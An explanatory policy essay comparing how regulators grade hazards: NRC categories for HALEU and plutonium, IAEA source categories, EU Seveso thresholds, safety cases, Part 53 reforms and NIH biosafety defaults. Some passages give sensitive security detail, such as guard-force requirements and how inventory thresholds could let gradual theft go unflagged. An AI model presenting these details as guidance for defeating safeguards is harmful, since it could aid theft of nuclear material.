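Much of their case is historical. In 1954, when the United States was planning to export research reactors, scientists at Los Alamos assessed uranium of various enrichments. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, concluded from this work that uranium below 10% could not be used in weapons in any quantity, but that uranium between 10% and 20% could be used if there was enough of it. Its original export rule therefore limited both enrichment and quantity, allowing uranium up to 20% only in small amounts. After a further study in the mid-1960s, the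 agency wrote security rules for American users that exempted any quantity below 20%, and in 1979 the NRC adopted 20% as the lower limit for weapons-usable uranium in its own rule on physical protection.

The details of why the quantity condition was dropped are still classified, but Kemp and colleagues offer some likely reasons. HALEU was rare, and a research reactor held too little of it to matter. Regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several research reactors at once. The industry representatives who advised the agency also expected plutonium to become the main reactor fuel, which may have made the added risk from HALEU look trivial. If this account is right, the 20% line was a reasonable shortcut while HALEU came in small amounts, but reactors that need hundreds or thousands of kilograms remove the reason for it.

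They asked Congress to commission a new study from weapons laboratory experts, with independent review, and to lower the enrichment limit based on its findings. On current evidence, they favoured restricting power reactor fuel to enrichment below 10 to 12%. If reactors use more highly enriched fuel, they wanted significant quantities of it in Category I, where the aim is to prevent theft, whereas the aim in Category II is to detect theft early.

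In a quick reply, *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, Cosgrove and Read (2024) found the technical case unconvincing and objected to how the limit had been reached. They wrote that the maximum enrichment should be set by weighing risks and benefits together, and that a lower limit would do real damage to nuclear technology. Kemp and colleagues did mention the costs, but expected them to be modest for many reactor designs. The disagreement is therefore partly about how heavy those costs are, which weapons physics cannot settle because it depends on engineering and economics.

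An open letter from the American Nuclear Society (2024), which represents more than 10,000 professionals, went further and accused the article of "hyperbole", according to Chemistry World's *War of words ensues over proliferation warnings on enriched nuclear fuel*. In a press release, the Society said that engineering a HALEU weapon would be highly complex, and impossible with certain types of fuel. It also objected that the critics were asking for a study while announcing its result. That objection has some force, because the article says a key outcome of the study should be a lower limit. Both sides cite the same 2023 report from the US National Academies, for points that are compatible. The critics point to its call for a review of HALEU, and the Society says that a unilateral American redefinition would run against it.

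The Society's president, Lisa Marshall, repeated the objection in *Science* in January 2025. Energy Central's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* quotes her argument that a domestic policy at odds with the international consensus would hinder efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that any change should involve the IAEA. The 20% line is useful partly because everyone uses it. Inspectors and exporters in different countries can agree on what highly enriched uranium means without sharing secrets about weapons, and a country that moved its own line would lose some of that benefit. Biosafety professionals make the same argument for keeping risk groups. It is a better reason to move a line together with others than never to move one, especially as the United States could protect HALEU more strictly at home without changing the international definition.

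Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is in charge of the US weapons stockpile, also replied in January. In her letter (NNSA, 2025), she listed reactor type, enrichment, fuel quantity and fuel form as important factors. She noted that all the articles had recommended a risk evaluation by her agency, and said it was finalising plans to commission a report from the National Academies. She added that the agency's existing evaluations were largely classified. Outsiders therefore cannot check the central question, and the published estimates on either side rest on open sources.

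In *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, Lyman (2025) considers how much HALEU should count as Category I. Such a threshold would restore the two-part rule of 1954. Small research reactors could keep their present tier, while a large fuel store would move up.

### What the NRC has changed so far

The NRC has kept the categories unchanged and is adjusting the protection required within Category II. After the attacks of September 2001, it ordered extra security at facilities with Category I and Category III quantities. Only research and other non-power reactors held Category II quantities at the time, and the NRC made individual arrangements for them. So when companies began applying for licences to handle HALEU, the staff were still working with rules from 1979. They have filled the gap case by case, adding licence conditions that depend partly on how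 attractive the material would be to a thief. Although a HALEU plant's category is public, much of its protection is not, and the NRC does not publish examples of the added conditions because they might help an attacker.

In June 2026 the agency proposed to put more of this into the regulations. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would require Category II sites to detect theft promptly, a stricter standard than the present "early" detection, and to match their protection to the attractiveness of the material. It would amend the definitions of "physical barrier" and "contraband", among others, but not those of the material categories, so no amount of HALEU would be Category I, as is the case now.

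The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) condemned most of the proposal, which would relax security at power reactors, but called the HALEU provisions a "bright spot". The group reads them as an admission that HALEU is more dangerous than regulators had assumed. The NRC gives a more guarded explanation, referring to studies since 2001 that found new vulnerabilities in the protection of nuclear material generally. It says that sites already in compliance would not have to change their programmes, and the provisions would therefore mostly affect new applicants. Comments closed on 27 July, and the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), a schedule from February, listed 23 November 2026 as the publication date for the final rule.

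### Form and irradiation

The American Nuclear Society's point about types of fuel applies well beyond HALEU. The NRC puts two kilograms of plutonium in Category I whether it is a lump of metal or spread thinly through several tonnes of waste, although the metal is far more useful to a thief.

The Department of Energy, which runs the US weapons laboratories and factories, builds this into its tiers. Its order on nuclear material control grades material by attractiveness, from A to E, and then sets the quantity for each category separately at each level. These are the figures for plutonium in the order's 2011 version:

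| Attractiveness level | What it covers | Plutonium needed for Category I |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Assembled weapons and test devices | Any amount |
| B | Pure products, such as metal components | 2 kg |
| C | High-grade material, such as oxides | 6 kg |
| D | Low-grade material, such as process residues that need extensive treatment | No amount; Category II from 16 kg |
| E | Everything else, including highly irradiated material | No amount |

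The Department's table separates dangerous material from merely regulated material better than the NRC's definitions do. It is harder to apply, because somebody has to decide whether a residue is high-grade or low-grade, and a factory has an interest in the answer. The table is also coarse for uranium below 20% enrichment, which it puts in level E in any form and any quantity. The fuel that alarmed Kemp and colleagues therefore falls in the lowest tier, Category IV, which the NRC does not have.

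The NRC does take account of form in some cases. To track material inside a plant, it divides strategic material into Category IA, which is directly usable in a nuclear explosive, and Category IB, which is everything else. Some directly usable material also goes into IB because it would be hard to steal unnoticed. This includes items too big to hide on a person, encapsulated items that weigh at least 50 kg, and material in containers that hold less than 0.05 formula kilograms each, since a thief would have to take more than a hundred containers to collect a formula quantity. These exceptions are based on risk rather than hazard, because a heavy casing makes theft less likely without changing the plutonium inside it.

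Fuel that has been in a reactor is full of fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms, so anyone who wanted its plutonium would have to handle the fuel remotely and separate the plutonium chemically. Specialists call such fuel self-protecting. The NRC exempts material from its main theft rules if it is hard to separate from other radioactive substances and gives off more than about 100 rem an hour at roughly a metre without shielding. At that rate, a person would receive an often fatal dose in four or five hours. The radiation would not disable a thief immediately, so the exemption relies on fear of death to deter theft.

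The radiation that makes spent fuel self-protecting also fades. Its most important long-lived fission products lose half their radioactivity in about 30 years, so old fuel slowly becomes easier to steal. Spent fuel can therefore move up a tier through age alone, whereas a microbe's risk group can change because medicine improves.

Irradiation also makes fuel a better target for sabotage, even though spent fuel is a poor target for theft, because an attacker who broke it open could spread its contents. The NRC has separate rules for theft and sabotage. In a June 2026 proposal, it argues that fresh fuel is no riskier in a storeroom at a power plant than it was on the lorry, and that the risk starts to increase when staff load it into the reactor. It therefore proposes to require the full staff-vetting programme from the first loading of the fuel instead of from its arrival. A single scale of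 one to three could not record both the fall in the risk of theft and the rise in the risk of sabotage.

### Radioactive sources: activity divided by danger

For cobalt-60, caesium-137 and other materials that people use in medicine and industry, the worry is injury by radiation, so the tiers depend on how much radiation the material gives off. The IAEA's safety guide on the categorisation of radioactive sources (2005) assigns each isotope a dangerous quantity, *D*. This is the activity that could kill or permanently injure someone if the source were out of control, for instance if a person carried it in a pocket or a fire scattered it. Activity, *A*, is the number of decays a second, measured in terabecquerels (TBq, a trillion decays a second). The trigger is the ratio *A*/*D*:

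- Category 1: 1,000 or more
- Category 2: 10 or more, but less than 1,000
- Category 3: 1 or more, but less than 10
- Category 4: 0.01 or more, but less than 1
- Category 5: less than 0.01, down to the level at which regulation stops

These categories have Arabic numerals and are separate from the NRC's Categories I to III. The two are easy to confuse because the NRC uses both. Dividing activity by *D* puts every isotope on one scale. *D* is 0.03 TBq for cobalt-60 and 0.1 TBq for caesium-137, so a given activity of cobalt ranks higher than the same activity of caesium.

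Ratios can also be added to categorize mixtures. A storeroom with 0.2 TBq of cobalt-60 and 0.5 TBq of caesium-137 has a total of 0.2/0.03 + 0.5/0.1, or about 11.7. Each source alone is in Category 3, but together they are in Category 2.

The IAEA also used judgment in assigning categories. In 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned cancer-therapy machine, and four people died from exposure to the caesium-137 inside. The source held about 51 TBq, and its ratio of roughly 500 would put it in Category 2. But the guide lists such machines in Category 1, because the IAEA considered how people use these sources and past accidents involving them. A regulator who sets tiers by formula can still correct the result for a whole class of equipment, provided the correction is public and applies to everyone.

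American rules on physical protection use the top two of these categories. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection* (2026) proposes to revise the rules, and the American Nuclear Society reports that the changes would exempt large components and material stored in robust structures. This scale would then depend on form too.

Regulators also have to decide which quantities are too small to need a licence. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC proposed a new table of exempt quantities on 5 October 2026. The new limits differ by isotope and derive from dose limits, which the NRC considers closer to the real risk than the old table. They were originally calculated to decide which containers need a warning label. They may not be suitable for exempting material from licensing, since an exempt holder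 may have no training and is never inspected.

### Chemical sites: the sum of fractions

In July 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin over the surrounding towns. The European Community passed a directive on major industrial accidents in 1982, and the third version, Directive 2012/18/EU, is now in force. It divides sites into a lower and an upper tier, and sets a threshold in tonnes for each tier for each dangerous substance or class of substances. The lower and upper thresholds are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, and 50 and 200 tonnes for anhydrous ammonia.

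A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia is below the lower limit for both. The directive then requires the operator to divide each quantity by its limit and add the results:

6/10 + 25/50 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

The total is at least 1, so the site is in the lower tier. The operator repeats the sum with the upper limits and gets 6/25 + 25/200 = 0.365, which is below 1, so the site is not in the upper tier. If it kept only 4 tonnes of chlorine, the first sum would be 0.9 and this rule would not put the site in either tier.

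The NRC's formula quantity is a sum of fractions written in another form. Dividing the formula by 5,000 gives uranium-235/5,000 + uranium-233/2,000 + plutonium/2,000, with the threshold at 1. The sum of fractions is more general because it needs only a limit for each substance and no common unit, so adding a substance requires only one new limit.

Adding fractions of limits assumes that dangers add up in proportion, so that half the limit of one substance and half the limit of another are as bad as the full limit of either. This is plausible for two toxic gases that could leak in the same accident, but less so for a toxic gas and a river pollutant. The directive therefore has separate sums for health hazards, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and environmental hazards, and it covers a site if any of the three reaches 1. The sums still miss combinations that are more dangerous than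 their parts, such as two harmless-looking chemicals that react to form a poisonous one. The directive addresses these elsewhere by counting dangerous substances that could foreseeably form if a process went out of control.

A regime has gaps where it does not add different materials into one total. Suppose a nuclear site has 900 g of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 9,000 g in HALEU. Each holding is nine-tenths of its Category II threshold, so the fractions would add up to 1.8. But the NRC's published definitions contain no formula for adding material from the two sides of the 20% enrichment line, so under their wording the site remains in Category III. The NRC could choose to close this gap through licence conditions.

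### What counts as one quantity

Each of these sums needs a rule about which material to include, and a firm near a limit may find it easier to divide its stock than to reduce it. Under the US rules on radioactive sources, material counts together if someone could reach it by getting through a single physical barrier. A company with two sources that together reach Category 2 can therefore stay below the threshold by keeping them in separate locked rooms. The separation still gives some protection, because a thief would have to break into both rooms to get a Category 2 quantity.

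The Seveso directive does not allow this. It counts everything in the whole area under one operator's control, since a fire in one building can spread to the next. An operator may leave out a substance only if the amount is 2% of the limit or less and it is stored where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. For its own sites, the Department of Energy also considers "roll-up", the possibility that an intruder could collect enough material from several lower-category areas to make a Category I quantity.

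American regulators initially exempted HALEU partly because each research reactor held too little to be a concern, and they judged that nobody would rob several of them. That judgement mattered as much to the exemption as the 20% enrichment limit, but the rule included only the limit.

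## What each tier requires: fixed controls, performance objectives and safety cases

Once a company knows the category of its nuclear material, it can look up how to guard the material and how often to count it. Regulators want these duties to be proportionate, which can mean two things. A duty can be proportionate to the danger, so that plutonium gets stronger locks than power-station fuel, or to what it achieves, so that nobody has to spend large sums removing a trivial risk. American nuclear security rules concentrate on the danger. British nuclear safety law also makes operators weigh the cost of each precaution against the risk it would remove.

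### What each category adds

The eCFR's *Licensee fixed site and in-transit requirements for the physical protection* requires a company with Category III material to keep it in a controlled area with an intrusion alarm or an equivalent, arrange for a watchman or an outside force to respond to intrusions, and have procedures for dealing with theft. Category II adds checks on site workers. Category I, covered by the eCFR's *Physical Protection Requirements at Fixed Sites*, adds an armed force.

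Accounting means measuring the material and keeping records that would show a loss. For Category III holdings above one effective kilogram, the eCFR's *Nuclear material control and accounting for special nuclear material* requires a full physical inventory at least every 12 months. For Category I, the eCFR's *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* requires one every two months for an initial period and at least every six months after that. For Category II, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) set a maximum interval of nine months between inventories, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) required an independent assessment of the accounting system at least every 18 months.

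| | Category III | Category II adds | Category I adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place | Controlled area with an alarm or similar monitoring | Lighting, and a vault-type room or approved cabinet for storage | At least three physical barriers, with an alarm between two perimeter barriers |
| Guards | A watchman or outside force to answer alarms | At least one watchman on each shift | Armed guards and a tactical response team |
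| Staff and visitors | No specific rule | Screening, badges and escorts | At least two people together in areas that hold the material |
| Searches | No specific rule | Random checks of vehicles and packages on the way out | Nearly everyone on the way into the site, and everyone twice on the way out of a material area |
| Inventory | Every 12 months | Every 9 months | Every 6 months |
| Independent assessment of accounting | Every 24 months | Every 18 months | Every 12 months |

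A company moving from Category III to Category II must add badges, background checks and a watchman. Category I also requires a tactical response team. Each member must carry a 9 mm semiautomatic pistol, and all but one must also carry a shotgun or a semiautomatic rifle. After the first year, every shift must hold an exercise at least every four months, and a third of the exercises must be mock attacks. A small difference in enrichment can trigger all of these requirements, because 5 kg of uranium-235 enriched to just under 20% needs only an alarm and someone to respond to it, while the same amount at 20% falls in Category I.

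Category I security must also be able to defeat a specified enemy, called the design-basis threat. The eCFR's *Purpose and scope* describes attackers with military skills who are willing to kill or be killed. They may have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicle bombs and help from an employee, and may attack several entrances at once or use a cyberattack. The published text doesn't give the number of attackers. The rules for the lower categories, which aim at early detection and recovery, don't specify an enemy, which makes it hard to judge whether a site has enough guards.

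The accounting rules differ in precision as well as frequency. In Category I, the standard error of the inventory difference must stay below 0.1% of the active inventory (roughly, the material that moves through a plant's books between two counts). For a plant with an active inventory of 1,000 kg of uranium-235, that limit is 1 kg. In Category III, twice the standard error must stay below 9 kg or 0.25% of the active inventory, whichever is greater. For the same plant, 9 kg is greater, so the standard error may be almost 4.5 kg.

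A Category I company must investigate an inventory difference that exceeds both 300 g of uranium-235 and three times the standard error. If the standard error is 0.9 kg, a shortfall of 2.5 kg does not trigger that investigation, so a thief could take a formula quantity over two inventory periods without triggering it. The NRC therefore also requires the company to monitor each stage of production with a test that has at least a 95% chance of detecting the sudden loss of a formula quantity, within three working days for the most readily usable material. The company must also look for patterns of small losses. The two searches at the exit also protect against gradual theft.

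Because even an honest count can rely on false records, accounting systems for Category II and above must be able to detect falsification by any one employee or by certain pairs acting together. FindLaw's *Nuclear material control and accounting for special nuclear material* lists this requirement for Category II.

### Prescriptive requirements

The requirements for rifles and fences are prescriptive, meaning that they name the control a company must put in place. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, contrasts such rules with performance-based ones, which specify a measurable outcome and leave the method to the applicant. It also separates deterministic rules, which don't account for how probable an accident is, from risk-informed rules, which do. A rule can be both prescriptive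 and risk-informed if a regulator used probabilities to decide which control to require.

Under a prescriptive rule, a company only has to show that it has the required control, because the regulator decided that the control was enough when writing the rule. An inspector can check compliance using a tape measure or a stopwatch, without expertise in nuclear security. For example, members of a Category I tactical team must run a mile in eight and a half minutes and, from a prone start, cover 40 yards in eight seconds.

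Under fixed controls, a site can have every item on the list and still be badly protected. In July 2012 Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two other peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12, a Department of Energy weapons complex in Tennessee, and reached the outer wall of the building that stores highly enriched uranium. The site had sensors, cameras and armed guards. But an important camera had been broken for months, the guards were used to false alarms, and those who heard hammering took it for maintenance work. Y-12 follows the Department's rules, not the NRC's, but any list of equipment can fail in this way.

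A fixed list can also shut out a better method that its writers did not think of. The Category I rules leave room for other methods. Their overall aim, in the eCFR's words, is "high assurance" that a site's activities will not harm national security, and NRC guidance describes two performance-oriented levels above the detailed measures. The NRC may accept other measures if it judges that the whole system still performs well enough, and it may require additional ones. With NRC approval, a company can also replace the standard fitness test with one based on the work its guards would do in a real attack, but the guards must then take the test every three months instead of once a year.

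The mock attacks test the result directly, and the NRC must observe one at each site every year. These exercises are probably the best check in the regime, although the company schedules them and gives the NRC 60 days' notice, so the guards can know when to be alert.

### Performance objectives

A performance objective names the result and leaves the means open. Plants that make nuclear fuel work under one of the clearest examples. The eCFR's *Performance requirements* ties the permitted likelihood of an accident to the harm it would do:

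| Dose to a worker | Dose to someone outside the controlled area | The accident must be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 rem or more | 25 rem or more | Highly unlikely |
| 25 rem or more, but less than 100 | 5 rem or more, but less than 25 | Unlikely |

A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American receives about 0.6 a year. Either dose is enough to place an accident in the corresponding row. The limits are four or five times stricter for outsiders, who did not choose to work with uranium. Similar limits apply to chemical injury. A company can meet the objective by making the accident less likely or less harmful, for example by using a smaller tank.

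In a framework for licensing reactors, the NRC drew the same principle as a curve, which allows frequent events only very small consequences and rarer ones larger consequences. It based the frequencies on international guidance and engineering judgement. The fuel-plant rule has only two steps. When the NRC (2000) adopted it, one commenter asked for a fuller scale that also included accidents likely to happen, but the agency made no change and pointed to its existing dose limits for normal operation. The agency did not grade criticality, an accidental chain reaction. Every process must stay below the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, in normal conditions and in any credible abnormal ones.

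Here the company has to prove much more than it does under a prescriptive rule. According to FindLaw's text of the regulations, its integrated safety analysis must identify possible accident sequences, estimate the likelihood and consequences of each, explain the methods used, and list every control the result depends on. The rule doesn't define "highly unlikely" numerically, so the company proposes a definition for the NRC to accept. NRC staff guidance suggests less than one in 100,000 a year for "highly unlikely" and less than one in 10,000 a year for "unlikely".

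Suppose a tank would overfill once in 20 years if nobody intervened, and two independent controls each fail to stop it one time in 100. The frequency of an accident is then

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000005 a year,

or one in 200,000, which is highly unlikely under the staff's guideline. Now suppose both controls share a power supply that is dead one time in 1,000. The chance that both fail is now about 0.001 + 0.0001, and the frequency becomes

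0.05 × 0.0011 = 0.000055 a year,

which is 11 times higher and only "unlikely". An inspector who confirms that both controls exist and work will not notice this. Somebody has to trace the wiring and ask whether the two controls are really independent.

The NRC can't test the estimate by waiting 200,000 years, so it reviews the reasoning and inspects the controls. These analyses usually fail because the analysts ruled out an accident or never thought of it. In 2016 Westinghouse opened an air scrubber at its fuel plant in Columbia, South Carolina, and found about 87 kg of uranium inside, three times the 29 kg that its criticality analysis allowed. No chain reaction occurred, but the analysis had wrongly assumed that little uranium would collect there.

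### Safety cases

In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites and attaches standard conditions to each licence. One of them requires the operator to produce safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. (Some AI developers have begun to write similar arguments about their models.)

Such an argument typically starts from a claim, for instance that the fuel will stay cool if the site loses its grid connection. The operator supports the claim by arguing that any one of three pumps is enough and that no single event could disable all three, and backs this up with test records, drawings and a fire study. A critic can challenge each step, for example by asking whether a flood could reach all three pumps. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled most of the plant's backup generators.

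The American fuel plant's analysis is a close relative, but its authors have dose limits to aim for. A British operator must also justify where it stopped. The law requires it to reduce risk as low as is reasonably practicable, which since a 1949 court judgment about a coal mine has meant taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a new valve would cut the chance of an accident that kills ten people from two in 10,000 a year to one in 10,000, over 40 years. On average it saves

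10 × 0.0001 × 40 = 0.04 lives.

British officials value a life at roughly £2 million, which makes the benefit £80,000. The operator may refuse to fit a valve that costs £10 million. It could not easily refuse one that costs £100,000, even though that is more than the benefit, because the law favours safety. ONR's published principles add numerical targets. ONR normally expects the risk of death from accidents at a site to be below one in 10,000 a year for any person outside it, and aims for one in a million.

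ONR's specialists examine samples of the safety case, concentrating on the parts where an error would matter most, and can withhold permission for the next stage of a project until the operator resolves their concerns. Site inspectors then check that the plant runs within the limits on which the case depends. Operators also have to review their cases, usually every ten years. This oversight requires inspectors with enough expertise to challenge the people who built the plant.

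A safety case can fail because its authors set out to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, and it missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that those involved had assumed from the start that an aircraft with some 30 years of service was safe, and had treated the work as paperwork. The document was long and the company had gone through the required stages, so it may have reassured people who would otherwise have looked harder.

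### The graded approach in practice

The IAEA's graded approach can be combined with any of these kinds of requirement. Under its guidance on research reactors, the operator and regulator first consider how much harm the reactor could do, based on factors such as its power, the amount and enrichment of its fuel and how close people live. They then decide how much effort each safety requirement deserves. Grading affects how an operator meets a requirement, but the IAEA does not intend it as a way to drop one. A small teaching reactor and a large research reactor both need a safety analysis and an emergency plan, but the teaching reactor's analysis can be much shorter, and its plan may cover little beyond the building.

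If the early judgement underestimates the potential harm, the analysis will therefore be shallow and less likely to reveal the mistake. Regulators can guard against this by basing the judgement on facts that the operator cannot easily dispute, such as the weight of the fuel.

The NRC's proposed Part 57 rule for microreactors combines a fixed limit with a performance test. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, an applicant would have to show that an accident would expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem. The reactor could also hold no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium. The dose test depends on the applicant's calculations, and the fuel limit would still offer some protection if those calculations were wrong. The NRC has asked for comments on whether to replace the fuel limit with another performance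 test, a change that would remove that protection.

### Part 53 and the executive order

American reactor licensing is moving further towards performance objectives. Since 29 April 2026, developers have been able to apply under a new set of rules called Part 53 (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*). Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes Part 53 as an optional, less prescriptive alternative to the older rules, Parts 50 and 52. Regulators wrote those rules mainly for large reactors cooled by ordinary water, and many of the detailed requirements make little sense for a reactor cooled by gas or molten salt.

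Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that Part 53 makes probabilistic risk assessment central to decisions on safety equipment, emergency planning and security, whereas it mostly has a supporting role in Parts 50 and 52. This method estimates how often each chain of failures would occur and what harm it would do. Applicants under Part 53 also propose their own measures of overall risk and the levels they aim to meet. The eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires only that these measures and levels be "acceptable" to the NRC and provide an appropriate level of safety. The fuel-plant rule, by contrast, states specific doses. Part 53 suits unfamiliar designs better, but two applicants may end up with different targets, and outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the NRC has relaxed its standards.

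Part 53 began as a response to the 2019 Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, as the NRC noted in the final rule. Late in its development, in May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and to reconsider the principle of keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. Campbell points out that the proposed Part 53 would have required reactor operators to run a programme based on that principle, and the final version does not. The NRC said its general radiation rules were sufficient. Like the British principle, the American one asks operators to keep reducing doses below the legal limit while the effort is reasonable, so dropping it would weaken the link between what a precaution costs and what it achieves.

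By October 2026 the order had led to many proposals and few finished rules. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that the first major change to reactor regulations under the order became final that month. The change lets applicants reuse evidence from demonstration reactors built for the Departments of Energy and War. A proposal to bring Parts 50 and 52 closer to Part 53 is still pending, according to the trade magazine POWER. In its September *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance counted eight proposals with comment periods in July and August alone and judged that the NRC had nearly finished proposing its rewrite of the regulations.

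The NRC is losing staff while it takes on this work. At a congressional hearing in May, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said that the departing staff were "the very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes him and reports that the White House budget plan for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. The NRC says it will still review every application independently. But it takes experience to notice that a probability estimate has overlooked a shared power supply, so performance objectives require more expertise than the rules they replace.

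### Does grading reduce harm or cost?

For security, the record can show very little, because thefts are so rare. Two commercial plants, in Virginia and Tennessee, hold Category I material today, and the main security rule dates from 1979. Including others that have since closed, that is roughly 100 plant-years without a publicly confirmed theft of a formula quantity. If thefts happened at random at a rate of *r* per plant per year, the chance of seeing none in 100 plant-years would be

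e^(−100*r*),

which is 5% when *r* is 0.03. At the usual 95% confidence, then, the record rules out only rates above 3% a year, or one theft per plant every 33 years. Nobody would accept that rate for bomb material. There is also no comparison group of similar plants with lighter security, so even a perfect record could not show how much of the credit belongs to the guards. The case for the armed teams rests on mock attacks and on reasoning about what a thief would need.

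Accidents at fuel plants are also too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison to show much about the effect of the 2000 rule. Near misses such as the one at Columbia are more common and would be a better measure, but plants that look harder for them will also report more.

There is more evidence on cost, though it is hard to interpret. American reactors produced about two-thirds of their maximum output in 1990 and about 90% in the early 2000s. Over that period, the NRC began to use risk estimates to decide which equipment and maintenance mattered most, so the increase could reflect a large saving from better-targeted rules. But many reactors were also sold in those years, and the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked the deregulation of electricity markets and the consolidation of reactor ownership to a 10% improvement in operating performance. Some of the remaining increase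 may have come from experience.

Supporters of licensing reform point to the old system's poor record. The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* observes that only two reactors approved under the 1989 process have reached commercial operation, and concludes that the new framework is a critical milestone for faster deployment. The figure is weak support for this conclusion, because the NRC licensed about a dozen other reactors under the same process that utilities abandoned or never started to build. Construction costs and cheap natural gas probably did more to stop those projects than the licensing rules.

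Part 53 is too new to have a track record. The NRC did not estimate how much time or money applicants would save even when it announced its October rule on demonstration data, which is meant to improve efficiency, according to The Hans India's *US eases licensing path for tested reactors*.

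## Agents that fit no tier, and mistakes in classification

A tier's requirements protect people only if the material is in the right tier. For a familiar microbe, scientists can look up its risk group (the class based on the disease it causes) and use that to choose a biosafety level. But researchers keep finding new microbes and building others that have never existed in nature, and they sometimes misidentify the microbe they are working with. NIH has default rules for unknown and modified microbes, which appear in its current guidelines, dated April 2024, and in revised form in the draft policy of August 2026.

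The draft is not yet in force. Comments close on 19 October. By 7 October NIH had issued no final version, and its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* web page still described the text as a draft. The final policy would take effect six months after publication, so the 2024 guidelines will bind NIH-funded institutions until April 2027 at the earliest.

### What to assume about an unknown microbe

NIH lists representative microbes in RG2, RG3 and RG4. In the draft, it forbids scientists from counting an unlisted microbe as RG1, the harmless group, just because nobody has recorded it as a cause of disease. They must assess it from its known and potential properties and its relationship to listed microbes. A soil bacterium whose nearest relatives are all harmless will probably still end up in RG1, but someone has to give the reason. Putting every unlisted microbe at BSL-4 by default would be safer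 but impractical, because most of the world's microbes do not have names.

The risk group of a genetically modified microbe's parent gives scientists a starting point for classifying it. Under the current NIH guidelines, experiments that insert new genetic material into RG2 microbes "usually" take place at BSL-2 and those with RG3 microbes "usually" at BSL-3, while those with RG4 microbes "shall" take place at BSL-4. Reviewers should consider a higher level if a strain is known to be more hazardous than its parent. A weakened (attenuated) strain may qualify for a lower level, as may a strain that has irreversibly lost the features that made its parent dangerous.

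Parentage is a less useful guide when a laboratory assembles an organism from several sources. Reviewers look at the highest risk group among the sources, the share of the genome that came from each, and what each piece is supposed to do. They start by assuming that every piece will work as it did in its original organism, unless scientists demonstrate otherwise. A piece often won't work that way, because a gene moved into a distant species may lack the signals that the new host needs to read it.

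Under the current guidelines, that demonstration can lower the required containment from BSL-4 to BSL-2. Scientists who copy DNA from an RG4 agent into a harmless bacterium may work at BSL-2 if they show that the bacterium contains only a "totally and irreversibly defective" fraction of the agent's genome. Without that evidence they must work at BSL-4, even if the fraction is in fact defective.

A combination can also be more dangerous than any of its parts. European rules for chemical sites add up the quantity of each substance as a fraction of its limit, which assumes that dangers accumulate in proportion, but living things are less predictable. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that mousepox virus with an added mouse immune-system gene killed mice that normally resist the disease. They were trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice, and the gene was harmless in its original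 source. In its current guidelines, NIH asks for at least two levels of analysis of a mixed organism, covering the risk groups of its sources and the functions of its sequences, and warns separately about combined effects. The draft adds a required third level, the probability of such effects. If reviewers suspect one, they can set a higher biosafety level until they know more.

For influenza, NIH partly replaces this judgement with a count of genome segments, of which the virus has eight. If the source of the majority always decided the level, a virus with seven segments from an ordinary RG2 strain and one from the 1918 pandemic strain would belong at BSL-2, even if the odd segment carried much of the danger. NIH therefore makes exceptions. A single gene from the 1918 virus, from the H2N2 viruses that circulated in people between 1957 and 1968, or from certain H5N1 bird flu viruses is enough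 to require BSL-3 with extra precautions. (H2N2 is on the list presumably because most people born after 1968 have never met it and have little immunity.)

### Asking NIH first

Some microbes are so new that even a careful local assessment would be mostly guesswork. The draft covers three kinds: "emerging" agents, newly identified in nature; "novel" agents, deliberately designed; and "zoonotic" agents, reasonably suspected of spreading from animals to humans. If the CDC and NIH manual has no risk group or recommended level for such an agent, the institution must ask NIH to set one, and its biosafety committee cannot approve the work until NIH answers.

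The request must describe the agent and any changes to it, the materials and types of experiment, and the committee's own risk assessment. The committee must also propose a biosafety level for each operation, with supporting data, and NIH then decides.

Forbidding work until there is an answer avoids choosing a tier on almost no evidence, but it delays research. ABSA International had asked NIH in March for a process that would ensure timely decisions on matters needing higher approval. The draft commits NIH to handling requests to lower containment "in a timely manner", but sets no deadline. Delay does the most damage in an outbreak of a new microbe, when doctors urgently need research on it.

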